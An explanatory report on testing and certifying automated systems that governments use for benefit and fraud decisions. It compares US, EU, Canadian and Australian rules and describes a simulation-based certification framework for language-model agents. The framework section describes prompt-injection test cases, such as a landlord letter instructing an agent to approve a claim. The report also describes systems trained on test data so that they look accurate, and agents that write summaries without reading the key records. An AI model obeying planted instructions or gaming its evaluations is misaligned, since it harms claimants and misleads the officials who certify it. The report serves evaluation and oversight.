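# Testing and certifying AI systems before governments use them to decide about citizens: what it can and cannot establish

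## What is checked before an automated government system goes live?

Governments use software to calculate benefits, select people for investigation and prepare refusals. An automated decision system is software that makes decisions about people or gives officials the main basis for them. Before such a system affects anyone, an agency can prove properties of its code, try it on invented cases, compare its outputs with past decisions, or run it without using its outputs while officials continue to decide. These checks differ in cost, in whom they put at risk and in how much they reveal about the system's later decisions. Some kinds of software can also be tested far more thoroughly than others.

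### Three kinds of system

Coded eligibility rules are the oldest kind of automated government system. Programmers translate a statute into instructions, and the program applies them to each file. France's family benefits agency, the Caisse nationale des allocations familiales (Cnaf), pays 13.8 million households a month and relies heavily on such programs. In 2024 it made 31.5 million checks on claimants' files, 92% of which were automatic corrections after data exchanges with other public bodies, according to Cnaf's *Présentation détaillée du « Datamining données entrantes » 2026* (2026).

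A program of this kind is deterministic, so the same file always produces the same answer. Goutagny, Fromherz and Monat (2024), in *CUTECat*, showed how thoroughly such a program can be tested, using a research version of the French housing benefit rules written in Catala, a programming language for legislation. Their tool runs the program on one case and records every condition that determined the calculation's path. It then reverses one of those conditions and uses a solver to find a new case that would take the other path. Because the program contains no loops, this process can reach every branch. The tool produced 186,390 test cases in under seven hours of computing time. Systems in actual use have often had much weaker testing. Canada's Phoenix payroll system caused pay problems for more than half of the country's civil servants and cost the government $2.2 billion in unplanned spending,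 when it was supposed to save $70 million a year.

Cnaf uses a risk-scoring model, which estimates probabilities from earlier cases, to choose which claimants its staff should check. The current model, in use since January 2026, estimates the probability that a household's file contains an overpayment of at least €600 in total that lasted at least six months. It is a logistic regression, a formula that adds up weighted characteristics of the household and converts the sum into a probability. Cnaf built it from 12,000 files that it had picked at random and investigated, 18% of which contained such an overpayment. The previous version led to 166,000 checks in 2024.

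Anyone who has the formula can confirm that the software computes the score correctly. It is harder to establish whether the score is accurate about people. The score is a probability, so one high-scoring household with a faultless file does not prove it wrong. Investigators have to check many files to estimate how often the model flags people who owe nothing, and that estimate has a margin of error. The files also have to be drawn at random, because checking only suspicious households reveals nothing about the rest.

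The newest kind of system is the language-model agent, which reads documents, plans its own intermediate steps and operates other software to carry them out. *Deutschland kann KI*, a report by Germany's federal digital ministry (BMDS), describes 20 pilot projects in 19 municipalities between March and May 2026. In the district of Borken, an agent sorted the paperwork in applications for care benefits and then examined the applicants' assets. It was 76.7% accurate on the sorting and 60% on the assets, against a target above 90%. Frankfurt and Düsseldorf developed a prototype that checks applications for housing-entitlement certificates, but they tested it on synthetic data and collected no figures from live use. A second phase, which Haufe's *Agentic AI Hub-Pilotprojekt des Bundes* dates from 7 September to 30 November 2026, mainly aimed to move the programme from pilots into regular operation.

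Agents are the hardest of the three to test. Their input is open-ended (scans, letters, free text), and the same input can produce different outputs on different days. In MeriTalk's *SSA AI Chief*, Brian Peltier, chief AI officer of the US Social Security Administration, described agentic AI as "nondeterministic" and called for constant testing and for sampling in production. The Australian government's testing standard, in the Digital Transformation Agency's *Statement 26*, warns that a single run of a test case may not show whether a system passes. It suggests repeated runs with a threshold and says that full test coverage may not be viable.

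No AI agent in the German pilots decided a case alone. But a human signature does not guarantee that a person made the decision. BMDS itself recommends training against automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without thinking it through. In France, Cnaf's ethics committee heard that Cnaf's risk score could legally count as an automated decision if the score proved decisive, even with a person involved.

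### The sequence of checks

Six checks are available, and the table sets them out roughly in order of how close they come to real use.

| Check | What it observes | Whom it exposes to harm |
|---|---|---|
| Proof | The code itself: a mathematical argument that no input, under stated assumptions, can break a given condition | Nobody |
| Simulation | Outputs on constructed cases, in an environment where they have no effect | Nobody |
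| Replay | Outputs on records of past cases, next to what officials decided or investigators found | Nobody through a decision, though the agency reuses people's records |
| Shadow run | Outputs on live cases, while officials decide without seeing them | Nobody through the system; officials' own errors continue |
| Pilot | Outputs in use on a limited number of live cases, with real consequences | The people in the pilot |
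| Post-deployment audit | Real decisions and their effects after the system has gone live | Everyone in the caseload, before the audit begins |

An agency cannot always choose freely from this list. A proof requires a precise description of both the system and the condition. Tuan and Sanyal (2026) point out in *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* that model checking, which explores all the states a system can enter, assumes well-defined rules for moving from one state to the next. Language-model agents lack such rules, so most of the evidence about an agent as a whole has to come from running it. They write that simulation provides "statistical confidence, not mathematical guarantees".

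Live cases bring in details that test designers did not think of. Tuan and Sanyal, for example, ran an agent in shadow mode at a Vietnamese commercial bank, where it screened new customers for money-laundering risk. It processed 27 cases correctly but missed two matches against a United Nations sanctions list. A simulation check then flagged the fault, which was a rule for romanising names that dropped the diacritics from Vietnamese ones. Such an error does no harm in a shadow run but would have had consequences in a pilot. Governments have to accept that risk to learn how officials and claimants respond to a system in use, as Amsterdam did before it gave up a model for screening welfare applications.

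An audit after deployment can draw on the whole caseload. The Center for Democracy and Technology, an American advocacy group, argued that audits before deployment are insufficient because they may miss how a system behaves in a particular context. Its comment is cited in *Proof of Claims and Trustworthiness* (2024), a page from NTIA, the US telecommunications agency. Cnaf's annual random checks can serve as an audit after deployment. Each year it investigates 6,000 files chosen at random, whatever their risk score, so the sample includes households that the model scored as low risk.

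### Verification and validation

A declared constraint is a written, checkable condition that a system should never, or only rarely, break. Verification means checking whether the system meets its declared constraints, while validation means checking whether those constraints are the right ones for the law and the people affected.

A simplified tax rule from Goutagny and colleagues shows the difference. Households pay 20% of their income, but those with an income of $10,000 or less pay 10%, and those with three or more children pay 15%. The rule doesn't settle the rate for a poor family with three children, because both exceptions apply and neither takes priority. Catala reports a conflict here. A programmer working in an ordinary language might pick 15%, and the program would then pass every test the same programmer wrote, so verification would succeed even though nobody with legal authority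 had chosen that rate.

Comparing two independent translations of a law into code can expose problems of this sort. *Catala* (2021) presents a program for the whole French family benefits calculation, which rests on 27 articles of the Social Security Code and several executive orders. It reports a discrepancy between this program and OpenFisca, an existing coding of the same rules. A mismatch means that one program has departed from the law or that the law is unclear, and finding out which requires a legal reading.

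Validation also covers a statistical model's goal. Cnaf's score is designed to find only overpayments, although a quarter of the sums corrected by its checks in 2024 were underpayments owed to claimants. Cnaf defends this choice by saying that 60% of overpayments remain uncorrected after two years, compared with 10% of underpayments. Tests can measure how well the score finds large overpayments, but they cannot determine whether inspectors should look for those first. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which issued welfare debts based on averaged income, is the best-known case of software that correctly applied an unlawful rule.

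### The parts of a certificate

The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Artificial Intelligence Certification* (2024) defines certification as a process in which an independent body attests that a system, product or organisation meets specified objective requirements. For a decision system, a certificate is a statement that a named version met named constraints, under named conditions, based on stated evidence. The certificate needs five parts before anyone can say what would breach it.

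The first check is of the system version. Tuan and Sanyal propose a digital signature that ties the certificate to the exact code, the language model's version and the formal description of the rules. Changing any of these would void the certificate. An agency that rents a language model from a supplier would lose its certificate whenever the supplier updated the model.

The certificate must also state the constraint and the version of the law or policy it is based on. *AI Deployment Authorisation* (2026) proposes a machine-readable licence, modelled partly on airworthiness certificates, that includes the policy version for each approved deployment.

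The certificate also needs to state its operating domain, the range of cases and conditions for which it should hold. Cnaf, for example, built its previous risk model on data from October 2015 to March 2017 and used it from late 2019 until replacing it in January 2026. Reforms changed the in-work benefit in 2019 and housing aid in 2021, so a certificate limited to the older rules would have stopped applying while the model was still in use. The format in *Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification* (2026) also prescribes what a system must do outside its domain, such as abstain or pass the case on.

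The tolerated failure rate is the share of cases in the operating domain in which the system may break the constraint. A percentage that sounds strict can still allow many failures at the scale of a state. Tuan and Sanyal set the approval threshold at a 95% pass rate. If the test scenarios resembled the real caseload, a system that just met this threshold would fail in 50,000 of every 1,000,000 decisions.

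The last part, the confidence level, is needed because tests cover only a sample of cases, so a poor system can pass by chance. At 95% confidence, a system whose true failure rate exceeds the tolerated rate would get the certificate at most five times in a hundred. A complete proof needs neither a failure rate nor a confidence level, but it must still state the version, the constraint and the domain.

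### An invented housing-benefit system

Suppose that a country runs a housing-benefit system that makes 1,000,000 decisions a year. It is invented, and the later calculations use it throughout. Coded rules, a risk score, an agent or a mixture of them could do the work inside it. The agency declares three constraints:

- The system never refuses a person who meets the statutory tests.
- It never stops a payment without notice.
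- Its false positive rates for any two listed groups differ by at most two percentage points.

Any refusal can break the first constraint, and a tester can tell only by knowing whether the person really qualifies. If a certificate tolerates one such failure in 10,000 decisions, a system that makes a million decisions a year could wrongly refuse 100 people annually and still meet the certificate's terms, even though the constraint uses the word "never".

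The second constraint is that notice must come before a benefit is stopped. A programmer can make the code block every stop until the claimant's file contains a notice, and a proof can show that no route through the code avoids the block. The proof cannot show whether the claimant received the letter, because delivery happens outside the code.

A single decision can't violate the third requirement, because it compares false positive rates between groups. A false positive rate is the share of people who did nothing wrong but whom the system flags. If each of two groups contains 100,000 such people, and the system flags 5,000 in one and 7,000 in the other, the rates are 5% and 7%. The system barely meets the requirement, although it wrongly flags 2,000 more people in the second group. To measure the gap, the agency must know which group each person belongs to and investigate to find out who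 did nothing wrong.

### Why the state is a special case

NTIA suggests that voluntary certification could help people navigate the AI market and encourage competition over trustworthiness. But benefit claimants cannot take a refused claim to another agency, so a certificate protects them only if it affects what the agency deploys.

Errors also fall on people with few means to contest them. A check by the French agency can involve a home visit, questions to neighbours and suspended payments, according to Génération-NT's *L'algorithme de la CAF est désormais dans le viseur de 25 organisations*. Bastien Le Querrec is a lawyer at La Quadrature du Net, a digital-rights group that is challenging the risk score in court. He told Viva Magazine's *La Quadrature du Net dénonce l'algorithme de la CNAF* that groups of claimants had reported having no access to a computer and being unable to reach offices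 or understand procedures. Le Querrec speaks for one side of the lawsuit, but obstacles like these would lead any agency that counts complaints to measure its errors to underestimate them.

A government's decisions must be lawful as well as accurate, and these requirements can conflict. Cnaf left the file holder's sex and address out of its new model because no benefit rule justified their use. It also excluded nationality, although benefit law sets special conditions for foreign nationals and the variable might have helped predict overpayments. According to Génération-NT, France's Defender of Rights, an independent authority, concluded in an unpublished opinion that the scoring tool appeared to check the poorest claimants too often and that a presumption of indirect discrimination seemed established. Cnaf describes the tool as a decision aid that looks for errors in declarations, but making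 it more accurate would not resolve the dispute.

The Schwartz Reisman Institute argues that governments must define what certification is for, because standards bodies lack the legitimacy to decide social objectives. But in a benefit system, the government that defines the objectives also runs the software and gains financially from some of its errors. It therefore matters more here than in most markets that the people who test a system are independent of those who build it. Australia's testing standard already requires agencies to ensure some independence between the two.

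## What do governments require before deployment?

The United States, the European Union, Canada and Australia all have written rules on testing AI before public bodies use it on people. As of December 2026, the American and Canadian rules bind agencies, while the EU's main duties start in December 2027. All four leave most of the testing to the agency or its supplier. The American, European and Canadian rules don't cover many programs that apply coded eligibility rules, which testers can examine more thoroughly than any other kind of system.

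### Federal agencies in the United States

*Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025), also known as memorandum M-25-21, sets the current rules for American federal agencies. Russell Vought directs the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees those agencies for the president. The memorandum's strictest requirements apply to high-impact AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety. A system remains in this category even if a person signs off on the decision.

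The memorandum presumes that AI is high-impact if it is used to decide applications for critical federal benefits, determine whether people remain eligible, detect fraud against government services or set penalties in benefit cases. The presumption also covers risk assessments of foreign nationals who want to enter or stay in the country. An official can rebut it by explaining in writing to the agency's chief AI officer why the system doesn't meet the definition of high-impact AI.

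The memorandum counts even the simplest models as AI, so it would cover a regression formula like Cnaf's. But it excludes systems "whose behavior is defined only by human-defined rules", so the testing requirement would not apply to a federal version of Robodebt, which used a fixed formula.

Agencies must test a high-impact system before deployment in a way that reflects expected real-world outcomes. The memorandum doesn't specify how many cases to run, what the cases should contain or what result counts as a pass. An agency that cannot see a supplier's code, model or data must test by other means. It can query the service and observe the outputs, or give the supplier evaluation data and get the results back.

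An agency can estimate a system's failure rate from outside by submitting cases whose correct answers it knows and counting the mistakes, but a proof requires access to the code. If the agency hands over its evaluation data, the supplier could train the system on the test cases. Vought warns that such training can make a system look accurate in tests but perform worse in use. The memorandum encourages agencies to check for this when they buy AI, but only "where practicable".

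The agency must also complete an impact assessment. It compares the system's expected benefit with the existing process and covers data quality, costs and possible effects on privacy, civil rights and civil liberties. It must also include a schedule for reassessment, and the agency must reassess the system after any significant modification. A reviewer from inside the agency who took no part in the development then comments on the assessment. An official must receive these comments before signing to accept the risk, but can sign even if the reviewer objects.

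Pilots are exempt from these minimum practices if they are limited in scale and duration and the chief AI officer certifies them. The agency must still apply the practices where practicable and, where possible, let people opt in or out with enough notice to make an informed choice. The memorandum sets no maximum number of participants or months. A benefits pilot could therefore affect real claims before the agency had finished the tests that full deployment requires.

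The chief AI officer can also waive a requirement for a particular system by finding in writing that compliance would leave people's safety or rights less protected overall, or would unacceptably obstruct the agency's critical work. The officer must recertify each waiver every year, and the agency must report it to OMB within 30 days and publish a summary. The memorandum doesn't require agencies to publish their test results. It also creates no rights for the public, so a refused claimant cannot use it to demand that an agency test its system.

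### How agencies stood at the April 2026 deadline

Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to adopt the minimum practices or stop using the systems that fell short. FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* reports on the answers and public inventories of 28 agencies the outlet contacted. The Department of Veterans Affairs filled in the compliance fields for all 90 of its deployed high-impact uses, some of which help review colonoscopies and breast exams. It retired four other uses or moved them back to pre-deployment, which exempted them from the requirements.

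The Department of Energy had listed Copilot Studio and Copilot for Microsoft 365 at Oak Ridge National Laboratory as high-impact, then decided that they were not. The Environmental Protection Agency did the same with an AI-powered records management system. These may have been reasonable corrections, since general office software is rarely a principal basis for a decision about someone's rights. But each agency's decision also removed its own duty to test.

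Some agencies also claimed more than their records supported. A NASA spokesperson said the agency's one high-impact use had the proper guardrails, but NASA's inventory showed that nobody had completed the independent review. The State Department gave no information about an appeal process for its two remaining high-impact uses. The departments of Transportation, Commerce, Justice, Homeland Security, and Health and Human Services had posted no updated inventories and did not respond to FedScoop.

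Waivers were rare. The Department of Energy had one for a document-search tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory, though it didn't class the tool as high-impact. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy and Technology told the outlet that agencies had been working on similar practices since March 2024, when the Biden administration introduced them. The article covers which steps agencies completed but gives no test results, so readers can't tell from it how often these systems make mistakes.

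### High-risk systems in the European Union

Annex III of the EU's AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689) lists high-risk uses, including AI that public authorities use to evaluate whether people are eligible for essential benefits and services, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. It also covers certain uses in policing, migration, asylum, border control, the courts, education and employment. It does not explicitly mention selecting claimants for checks, so an agency like Cnaf might argue that its risk score falls outside the list. The American list explicitly includes fraud detection.

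Like the American memorandum, the Act does not cover software that only executes rules written by people, though it covers some expert systems that draw inferences from encoded knowledge. A provider, meaning the organisation that develops a system or has it developed under its own name, can also exempt a listed system if it concludes that the system poses no significant risk, for instance because it performs a narrow procedural task. The provider must document that conclusion before the system goes on the market. Providers cannot exempt systems that profile individuals.

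A high-risk system needs a conformity assessment before anyone puts it into service. According to the European Commission's *Article 43*, providers carry out this assessment themselves for every category in Annex III except biometrics. No notified body, an independent organisation that a member state has authorised to assess products, takes part. The provider of a biometric system needs an outside assessor if it hasn't applied the relevant standards in full. If police, immigration or asylum authorities will use the system, a market surveillance authority does the outside assessment.

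Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control*, a law firm's copy of the legal text, lists three checks for self-assessment. The provider verifies that its quality management system meets the Act's requirements, examines its technical documentation to assess whether the AI system complies, and checks that the design and development process matches that documentation. A benefits agency that builds its own system is the provider, so it would assess itself. The result would not be a certification under the Schwartz Reisman Institute's definition, which requires an independent body.

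The Act is more specific about testing than the American memorandum. Article 9 requires providers to test a high-risk system before it goes into service, against metrics and probabilistic thresholds that they have defined in advance and that suit its intended purpose. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, which the provider must declare in the instructions for use. For a benefits system, the provider chooses the threshold, runs the test and decides whether the system has passed. An authority can challenge the result later, but nobody outside the provider has to approve it before launch.

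Public authorities have a separate duty to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before they use a high-risk system, according to *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024*, an introduction to the Act that shares the law's title. They must describe how and how often they will use the system, whom it is likely to affect, how it could harm them, and how the authority will oversee it and handle complaints. They don't have to run any tests. The 2026 amendments let them refer to an existing data-protection assessment where it already covers the same points.

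One of those amendments matters for the invented housing-benefit system's third constraint, which limits the gap between groups' false positive rates. Measuring that gap can require sensitive data, such as ethnicity or health. The amended Act allows providers and users of AI to process such data to detect and correct bias, if this is strictly necessary and no other data, including synthetic data, would suffice. They must restrict access to the data and delete it once they have corrected the bias. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) gives eligibility and risk-scoring tools for public permits as an example of where such bias can arise.

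### The EU's dates and missing standards

The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Regulation 2026/1744, which entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III. The delay covers the classification of systems, the requirements that a conformity assessment checks and the fundamental rights impact assessment. As of December 2026, the Act does not yet require a benefits agency to comply with any of these rules.

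Public authorities have more time to comply for systems already in use. Under the amending regulation, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a high-risk system that went into service before 2 December 2027 comes under the Act only if its design changes significantly on or after that date. This exemption has no end date for systems intended for private companies, but for those intended for public authorities it ends on 2 August 2030, and providers and deployers must comply by then even if the system has not changed.

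Suppose the invented housing-benefit system belongs to an EU country. If it goes live in November 2027 and its design doesn't change, the agency has until August 2030 to comply. If the agency significantly changes the design in March 2028, the requirements apply from then. A new system that goes live in January 2028 must comply from its first day. At 1,000,000 decisions a year, the system launched in November could make about 2.7 million decisions between December 2027 and August 2030 without having to comply.

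The transition rule applies to a type and model of system, not to each installation. According to the regulation's preamble, later copies are covered if at least one unit was lawfully on the market or in service before the deadline. If one town installed a benefits product in 2027, another could buy the same design in 2028 and use it without a conformity assessment until August 2030.

The main reason for the postponement was that the supporting standards were late. Harmonised standards are technical standards that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request, and a provider that follows them is presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirements. In July 2026 the regulation's preamble cited delays to both these standards and the national authorities that will enforce the Act. Until the standards are ready, a provider has to work out for itself what level of accuracy is "appropriate"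 for a system that refuses benefits.

### Canada's impact levels

Canada's rules cover a wider range of technology. The 2023 version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* applies to any system, tool or statistical model, explicitly including rule-based systems, that a federal department uses to make an administrative decision or a related assessment about a client. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* narrows this to systems that replace or assist human judgment. Software that automates calculations or applies straightforward legal criteria, such as a minimum age, is outside the directive. The Canada Revenue Agency is also exempt because of the law that established it.

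The guide treats pilots differently than the American memorandum does. A pilot counts as production if its outputs contribute to decisions about real clients, so the department must meet the directive's requirements before the pilot begins. Experiments are exempt if they run in a test environment and their results affect nobody.

The 2023 version of Canada's directive requires departments to develop processes, before production, for testing their data and models for unintended bias and other factors that could unfairly affect outcomes, but it sets no pass mark. Its rules on access to suppliers' software are stricter than the American memorandum's. Departments must receive every released version of proprietary components, and the government must keep the right to test them for an audit, investigation or court case. The government amended the directive on 24 June 2025 and strengthened its provisions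 on testing and monitoring, according to the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government*.

Other requirements depend on a score. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, as described on a page updated in May 2026, has 65 questions about risk and 41 about mitigation. The risk answers can total up to 169 points, and the percentage of those points a system receives determines its expected impact level. Level I (little or no impact) covers scores up to 25%, Level II (moderate) up to 50%, Level III (high) up to 75%, and Level IV (very high) anything above 75%.

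If a department earns at least 80% of the available mitigation points, the tool deducts 15% from its risk score, which can lower the system's level. For example, a system with 95 risk points scores 56%, which is Level III. With 62 of the 77 mitigation points, its risk score falls to about 81 points, or 48%, which is Level II. The directive's 2023 version requires a human to make the final decision and the department's deputy head to approve the system at Level III, but requires neither at Level II.

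The tool also tells departments to choose the lowest-scoring option when they don't know the answer to a question, so not knowing the answer to a risk question lowers the impact score. Departments complete the questionnaire at the start of the design phase, then again before production to confirm that the answers describe the system they built. They publish the final results.

The Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* explains that projects at Level II and above also need peer review. The 2023 version asks for at least one qualified expert at Levels II and III and at least two at Level IV. Reviewers can come from universities, research organisations, other parts of government or a contracted company. The department must publish the review, or a plain-language summary, before the system goes into production. Alternatively, it can publish the system's specifications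 in a peer-reviewed journal, in which case experts would review the design but not necessarily the finished software.

### Australia's testing standard

The standard from Australia's Digital Transformation Agency gives the most practical advice on how to test. Its Statement 26 requires agencies to keep formal test data separate from development data and to define in advance what makes a test case pass or fail. Where no complete specification exists, an agency can compare the system with a reference, such as manual processing or an earlier version of the software. This comparison shows whether the two differ, but it can't reveal a mistake that both make.

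Statement 26 also suggests metamorphic testing, which checks how the output changes when a tester changes the input. It is useful when nobody can specify the exact right answer. In the housing-benefit example, a tester could reword an applicant's letter without changing any facts and check that the decision stays the same. If the benefit falls as income rises, the tester could raise only the income and check that the payment doesn't increase. A system can pass both checks and still be wrong about the original case.

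Much of the standard's advice on the strength of evidence is recommended rather than mandatory. The standard recommends that agencies measure test coverage, understand the limits of synthetic data, document how much real-world testing they did and why they chose those cases, and determine the statistical significance of the results. An agency could therefore meet the mandatory criteria of Statement 26 without establishing how much confidence its test results justify.

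### Who decides what failure rate is acceptable?

The four sets of rules compare as follows.

| | Who tests | Against what | Numerical threshold | Who reviews | What is published |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | The agency, or the supplier using the agency's data | Expected real-world outcomes | None | Someone inside the agency but outside the project | An inventory of AI uses, and summaries of waivers and of decisions that a presumed high-impact use is not one |
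| European Union, from 2 December 2027 | The provider, which may be the agency itself | The Act's requirements | Required, but the provider chooses the number | The provider, except for some biometric systems | A database entry with a summary of the rights assessment; police and migration entries are not public |
| Canada | The department | Unintended bias and other unfair effects | None for errors; the percentages rate impact | Qualified experts, from Level II | The impact assessment, and the peer review or a summary |
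| Australia (Statement 26) | Testers with some independence from the developers | Criteria that the agency defines | Left to the agency | Peers | No publication requirement |

None of these texts sets an acceptable failure rate for decisions about citizens. The EU comes closest, because providers must set a probabilistic threshold before they test, and future harmonised standards could make that duty more precise. Canada's percentages measure how serious a system's effects could be, so a department could publish a Level II result without stating how often its system is wrong.

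Regulators use statistical tests in other fields, and the Digital Transformation Agency cites the EU's rules on systems that detect drowsy drivers as an example. Wrongful refusals of benefits are harder to regulate this way, because each one is unlawful and a government that set a tolerated rate would be accepting some of them in advance. Some researchers nevertheless propose that regulators set the acceptable probability of failure themselves.

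Without such a figure, the agency or its supplier decides how many errors to tolerate. The agency behind the housing-benefit system could accept one wrongful refusal in 10,000 decisions, or one in 20, and the American, Canadian and Australian testing rules would not rule out either. An EU authority could object that one in 20 is not an appropriate threshold, but for a benefits system it would probably do so only after the system was in use.

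## How does certification by simulation work?

To certify a system by simulation, testers run it on constructed cases whose correct answers they know, and let it go live only if the share it gets right reaches a pass mark. Tuan and Sanyal have worked out a detailed version for companies that use language-model agents. They tried parts of it in finance, insurance and health care, but not in government. The invented housing-benefit system, with an agent doing the work, can show what each step would require of a public agency.

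### The operational envelope

The agency first defines what the agent may do. Tuan and Sanyal call this definition the operational envelope and divide it into five parts. Their example is an agent that looks for money laundering under American rules.

| Part of the envelope | Money-laundering agent | Housing-benefit agent (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted actions | Flag suspicious activity, file reports, escalate; not approve loans or execute trades | Request documents, calculate an award, draft a refusal, escalate; not change a claimant's bank details |
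| Subject areas | Money laundering, identity checks, sanctions | Income, rent, household composition |
| Safety properties, which must hold in every run | Never tell customers about a suspicious-activity report on them | Never refuse a person who meets the statutory tests; never stop a payment without notice |
| Governance constraints | Federal regulations and regulators' guidance | The housing-benefit statute and its notice periods |
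| Autonomy level | Acts alone within its limits and escalates when unsure | An official approves every decision |

The framework has four levels of autonomy. At the first, a person approves every action. At the second, a person approves the agent's plan. At the third, the agent acts alone within set limits and escalates when unsure. At the fourth, it reports only after it has acted. Each step up requires more scenarios and a higher pass mark, so the agency would have to retest the housing-benefit agent to a stricter standard before letting it issue refusals itself.

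A run complies with the envelope if every step uses a permitted action, stays within the listed subjects and breaks none of the safety properties or legal rules. This test works for the agency's first two constraints, on wrongful refusals and on notice, but the agency would have to measure the gap between groups' false positive rates separately.

### Writing the scenarios

The scenarios come from an ontology, a formal model of an industry's roles, concepts and rules. For every rule, Tuan and Sanyal's algorithm generates at least two cases, one in which the agent should apply the rule and one in which it should detect and reject a violation. If the rule contains a number, the algorithm adds cases just above and below it. It also generates scenarios in which the agent must calculate or interpret each of the industry's metrics. For every permitted action, it adds hostile cases, such as a document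 with hidden instructions or a customer who tries to persuade the agent to skip a check. Finally, it removes duplicates.

Suppose the housing-benefit statute sets an income limit of $2,000 a month. The algorithm might generate one applicant with an income of $1,500, who should receive the benefit, and one with $3,000, who should not. It would add applicants with $1,999 and $2,001. A hostile case could include a scanned letter from a landlord containing an instruction for the agent to approve the claim.

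These cases would still miss a common programming mistake. If the law grants the benefit for incomes up to and including $2,000, but the system requires an income below $2,000, the two give the same answers at $1,999 and $2,001. They differ only at exactly $2,000, and the algorithm as published does not require testing that case.

It also works through the rules one at a time, but many legal errors arise when two rules apply to the same person. Goutagny and colleagues built a tool that catches such conflicts in coded rules, so if the agent uses coded rules to calculate the award, the agency can test that part separately.

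The scenario algorithm is only partly built. Tuan and Sanyal's software currently fills in templates, and people then curate the results. In the pilot, a language model wrote the scenarios with the ontology in its prompt.

### Judging the answers

A short program can check whether the agent awarded the right amount, but not easily whether a refusal letter gives a legally correct reason. The framework therefore uses a second language model, the judge, to assess such answers. The judge checks whether the agent applied the regulations correctly, used terms and figures accurately, stayed inside its envelope and resisted manipulation. It returns a pass or fail, a score between 0 and 1, and a written explanation.

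Language-model judges also make mistakes. Tuan and Sanyal cite research in which these judges agreed with human ones more than 80% of the time on open-ended answers, but tended to favour longer answers and their own writing. Tuan and Sanyal expect fewer problems with narrow yes-or-no questions about a regulation, though they have not yet compared their judge with human experts.

Even a good judge can be too imprecise to check a strict constraint. Suppose the housing-benefit agent wrongly refuses one applicant in 10,000 and the judge wrongly fails 1% of correct answers. In 10,000 scenarios, the agent would make about one error, and the judge would fail about 100 correct answers. Officials could recheck the failed cases by hand, but a wrongful refusal that the judge passed would be much harder to find among the other 9,900.

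Some agent behaviour can be marked without a judge. In *Read and Ignore*, Kozachek and Srivastava (2026) built four public-service workplaces out of files, including one for a city's participatory budget and one for a hospital's ward plan. The files contain pending reviews, gaps and inconsistencies, and a tester can look up how each should be resolved. Fixed rules classify each of the agent's actions and compare what it writes with the records. For comparison, a calibrated language-model judge was 82% accurate at classifying agents' actions in an earlier set of runs.

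Agents told to summarise the files produced something in 86% of runs but opened the main records in only 50%. The rules caught this problem, but a judge that saw only the finished document could miss it. A housing-benefit agent that behaved this way could write a fluent refusal without reading the applicant's income statement. Most of the ten models were small and several were more than a year old, so current agents may do better. An agency can run the same check on any agent that logs which files it opens.

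### The verdict, the certificate and the gate

The framework approves an agent that passes at least 95% of its scenarios, rejects one that passes fewer than 80%, and requires an authorised person to review any agent in between before deployment. With 1,000 scenarios, the housing-benefit agent would need 950 passes for automatic approval and at least 800 to avoid rejection. Tuan and Sanyal describe both thresholds as illustrative and have not calibrated them against the number of incidents that approved agents later cause.

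The signed certificate records the envelope, each scenario and its result, the verdict and the date. It cannot be transferred to another agent. It expires after a set period, which offers some protection if the caseload changes. It would also lapse if parliament raised the income limit to $2,200, even if the agent had not changed. The framework also requires the scenarios to cover at least 95% of the applicable rules.

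A deployment gate then enforces the verdict. Tuan and Sanyal want to build it into the computing platform so that the agent's software cannot bypass it. The gate would operate in production but not in development or staging environments, where programmers try out changes. A public agency would therefore have to classify any pilot on real claims as production, or an uncertified agent could affect claimants.

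The middle verdict is another weak point. The framework requires the reviewer to have a certain level of authorisation but not to be independent, so a manager who wants the system launched could approve it. The gate and the software that would run the scenarios in isolation don't exist yet. Tuan and Sanyal have tested only one component of the design, the judge.

### What the pilot found

The pilot compared four ways of getting a language model to write test scenarios for five combinations of industry and country: financial technology, insurance and health care in the United States, and banking and insurance in Vietnam. For each combination and method, the model wrote three suites of 30 scenarios, for a total of 1,800. Tuan and Sanyal measured how many of 125 legal requirements, 25 per combination, the scenarios tested. They also planted 25 faults in agents' instructions, such as a required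 solvency margin of 80% instead of 100%, and checked whether the scenarios exposed them.

| Method | What the model received | Requirements covered | Planted faults detected when run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | The agent's role and industry | 41% | 48% |
| Personas | The same, plus five types of user and six types of scenario | 33% | 53% |
| Text excerpts | The role and industry, plus eight passages drawn from the ontology | 45% | 57% |
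| Ontology | The role and industry, plus the structured ontology with 30% of its rules removed | 48% | 40% |

The ontology method covered 48.3% of the requirements and the persona method 33.1%, a statistically significant difference. The ontology method also covered more than the plain prompt and the text excerpts, but those differences were not significant after correction for multiple comparisons. In Vietnamese banking, the excerpts covered 57% and the ontology method 49%. The ontology method's scenarios were slightly more specific to each industry than those of the other methods. But the pilot does not show that an agency would cover many more requirements by building a formal model of its rules instead of giving a language model the text.

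All four methods fell far short of the required 95% coverage, partly because the test suites were small. The algorithm requires at least two scenarios per rule, so 30 scenarios can test at most 15 rules, or 60% of a 25-item checklist, unless some scenarios test several rules at once. A real certification could use many more scenarios. No agent in the pilot reached the 95% pass mark for approval either.

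The suites exposed between 40% and 57% of the planted faults, and Tuan and Sanyal found no significant difference between the methods' detection rates. If the same rates applied to the housing-benefit agent, its tests would miss about half of the faults in its instructions, and the agent could be approved with those faults.

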